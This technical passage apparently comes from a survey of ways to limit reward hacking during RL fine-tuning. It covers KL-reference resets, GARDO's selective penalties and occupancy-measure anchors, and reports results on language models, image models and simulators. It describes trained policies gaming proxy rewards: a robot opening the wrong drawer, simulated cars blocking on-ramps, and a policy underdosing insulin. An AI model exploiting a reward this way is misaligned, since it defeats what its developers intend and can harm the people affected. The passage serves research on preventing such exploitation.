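Another option is to keep the KL penalty at full strength but reset its reference to the current policy every so often. The policy then no longer incurs a penalty for what it has already learned. As in reward-weighted regression, each round applies the exponential tilt to the previous round's result. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds with reward r is

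πk ∝ π0 exp(kr/β) = π0 exp(r/(β/k)),

which is the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a penalty of β/k.

As k grows, β/k approaches zero and the protection disappears. The table is for an exploit that the base policy produces once in a million attempts. It assumes β = 0.2 and a reward of 1 for the exploit and 0 for everything else. The last two columns give the smallest KL divergence consistent with the change in the exploit's frequency.

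| Rounds | Equivalent β | Exploit's frequency | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 77% | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.25 | 13.8 |

By the fourth round, the robot exploits the reward almost every time, yet the KL that training penalises could be as low as 0.25 nats. An engineer who uses resets should therefore keep a copy of the original base policy and also track the distance from it.

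Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive the β/k result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then report an experiment that the result doesn't explain. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model as the proxy and a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The table shows how often the larger reward model rated a trained model's summary above a reference summary.

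| Language model | KL penalty, fixed reference | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues compared runs of the smaller Pythia model with resets at β = 0.3 and without them at β = 0.06, which should lead to the same optimum after five rounds. By step 1,200 the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to β/k in round k also helped, though less than resets did.

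They explain the result by the route training takes, since the theoretical endpoint is the same. Within each round, the reward climbs quickly and then levels off. If training continues after that, the policy settles where small changes to its weights make little difference to the reward. The next round then starts from one of these "flat" policies, whose outputs the reward model scored more accurately.

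This mechanism may not stop the policy from opening the wrong drawer. Many slightly different ways of opening the upper drawer probably earn a high Robometer score, so this exploit could be a flat optimum too. Ackermann and colleagues warn that favouring flatness could lead to a flat but incorrect optimum, though they did not see this happen. The benefit of resets also depended on the task. On general instructions, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, resets did half a point better than a fixed reference with the smallest model, half a point worse with the middle one and 3.6 points worse with the largest.

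All of that evidence comes from language models. On simulated robots, IRPO improved several policies by updating the reference policy, but it trained on the tasks' own rewards, so its results don't show whether a moving reference reduces reward exploitation.

### Penalising only where the reward is doubtful

A KL penalty is unnecessary where the reward is right, so *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies one selectively to text-to-image diffusion models. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image outscores under the training reward, then subtracts the average share that the image outscores under two other reward models. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the training reward but an average of only 40% on the others gets a difference of 55 points, which suggests that its high reward may be false.

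GARDO applies the KL penalty to the roughly 10% of images with the largest differences. It also resets the reference when the policy has moved far enough or after a set number of steps, and it gives extra credit to good images that look unlike the others in their group.

He et al. ran separate experiments on two rewards. One measures whether the image contains the requested text, and the other measures whether it shows the right objects in the right numbers and positions. The quality score comes from HPSv3, a human-preference model that was not used in training.

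| Training | Text accuracy | Quality | Diversity | Object accuracy | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| RL without a penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity credit | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

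GARDO reached the accuracy of unpenalised training while avoiding most of the quality loss that such training caused. On the object task, its quality still fell slightly below the original model's, while penalising every image kept quality higher but lost much of the accuracy. The diversity credit accounts for part of GARDO's advantage, and these results don't separate the effect of selective penalties from that of resets.

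The method also let the model learn something the original could barely do. After training with GARDO on images of one to nine objects, the model drew exactly ten objects in 38% of attempts, compared with 1% for the original model. Training with no penalty reached 28%, and training with a penalty of the same strength on every image reached 9%.

He and colleagues tested GARDO on images, not robots. Of the robot methods described above, DICE-RL is the closest to GARDO, but it uses value estimates to decide when to drop its penalty and doesn't check whether several reward models agree. Adapting GARDO to a robot would mean scoring each video with at least one more reward model. He and colleagues say the need for extra reward models is their main limitation, and they are unsure how well the approach would scale to video generation.

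A harder problem is that reward models can share a mistake, and the check catches only mistakes that the second model doesn't make. In the drawer task, Robometer and RoboReward-8B both scored wrong-object failures about as highly as successes. If one served as the training reward and the other as the check, both would probably rank a wrong-drawer execution near the top of the batch. The difference between their rankings would then be small, and the execution would escape the penalty.

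Even with a perfect check, a KL penalty does little to stop a common mistake from becoming more common. A selective penalty could use a much larger β without slowing the rest of training. But if engineers can identify the executions with false rewards, correcting the reward is more direct.

### Measuring the states the robot reaches

The anchors discussed so far mostly compare actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state, or each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less.

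A small change in a robot's actions can cause a large change in its occupancy, the distribution of states it visits. Suppose the robot chooses a drawer in the first of 75 decisions and spends the rest of the episode beside it. If fine-tuning doubles the wrong-drawer rate from 14% to 28% and changes nothing else, the KL between the old and new action distributions averages about 0.001 nats per decision. But the robot now spends twice as much of its time at the wrong drawer, so the KL between the old and new state distributions is about 0.07 nats, roughly 75 times larger. Summing the action KL over the episode would also reveal the change.

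An anchor can also penalize a change in action that has no physical effect. Once an empty gripper has closed completely, commands of 0.9 and 1.0 leave it in the same position. If the base policy outputs 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.01, switching to 1.0 adds 50 nats of divergence per decision without changing any state. An anchor on states and actions together penalizes that difference, but an anchor on states alone does not.

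Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ in the situations the base policy reaches. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)],

where each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average ratio of the new occupancy to the old one, taken over what the new policy does, minus 1. If ρ is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the formula no longer rules out a loss.

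The guarantee is weak for a poor proxy. A given χ² allows the proxy to rise by at most √χ² standard deviations, and the bound is positive only if the actual rise exceeds a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of that maximum. This fraction is 60% when the correlation ρ is 0.8 and 92% when it is 0.4. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* objects that the method optimises against one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee for others with the same correlation, and it proposes training against the worst of them.

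Chi-squared also penalises rare situations far more heavily than KL does. The table gives the smallest possible divergence for a given change in the share of time the robot spends in a situation. It lists √χ² because the penalty uses that quantity.

| Change in share of time | KL (nats) | √χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 14% to 28% | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% to 90% | 5.9 | 28 |
| One in a million to 50% | 6.2 | 500 |

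KL is nearly the same for the last two rows, while √χ² differs by a factor of about 18. An engineer could therefore use √χ² to let a robot learn a skill it rarely shows while still excluding much rarer accidents. Neither measure does much to prevent the wrong-drawer error.

The occupancy divergence has no simple formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network to distinguish situations the current policy reaches from those the base policy reaches. The network's output estimates the log-ratio of the two occupancies, and training subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever that ratio is high. The network has to keep learning as the policy changes.

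The researchers tested this in simulators, none of which involves a robot arm. In the traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers, and the proxy reward is average speed. Without an anchor, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Of the other proxies, one leaves out the political damage from pandemic lockdowns, one favours cheap insulin treatment over a patient's health, and one rewards a robot on a grid for standing where all its tomatoes look watered. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

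| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without an anchor | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with χ² on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Proxy with χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
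| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In the clearest case, blood glucose control, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The action penalty prevented the worst exploitation but did not improve on the base policy. The penalty on states and actions achieved most of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. Using KL instead of χ² on the same occupancies worked almost as well on this task (−48.9), so most of the benefit came from measuring which states the policy visited.

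The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. In traffic, the ordinary KL penalty already produced most of the possible gain, and the penalty on states alone barely improved on the base policy. In the pandemic simulator, every anchored policy remained far below the one trained on the true reward. Each figure also uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which an engineer with only a proxy reward could not identify, though Laidlaw and colleagues found that occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

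An occupancy anchor is attractive for a robot arm because it could avoid penalising harmless changes in movement. Such changes probably account for much of the distance between Luo and colleagues' Robometer policies and the base policy, and an anchor that compared only how far each drawer opened would not penalise them. The engineer would have to choose those measurements and obtain them reliably, which is easy in a simulator and harder from camera images. A network could compare raw images instead, but it might penalise a change in lighting.

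An occupancy anchor would still not distinguish opening the right drawer from opening the wrong one, because the control policies' better outcomes require nearly as much divergence from the base policy as the exploiting policies' outcomes do. The guarantee would not help either, because Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as hacking the reward only if its true reward falls below the base policy's. Robometer training raised the success rate, so if success is the true reward, a policy that also opened the wrong drawer far more often would not count as hacking.
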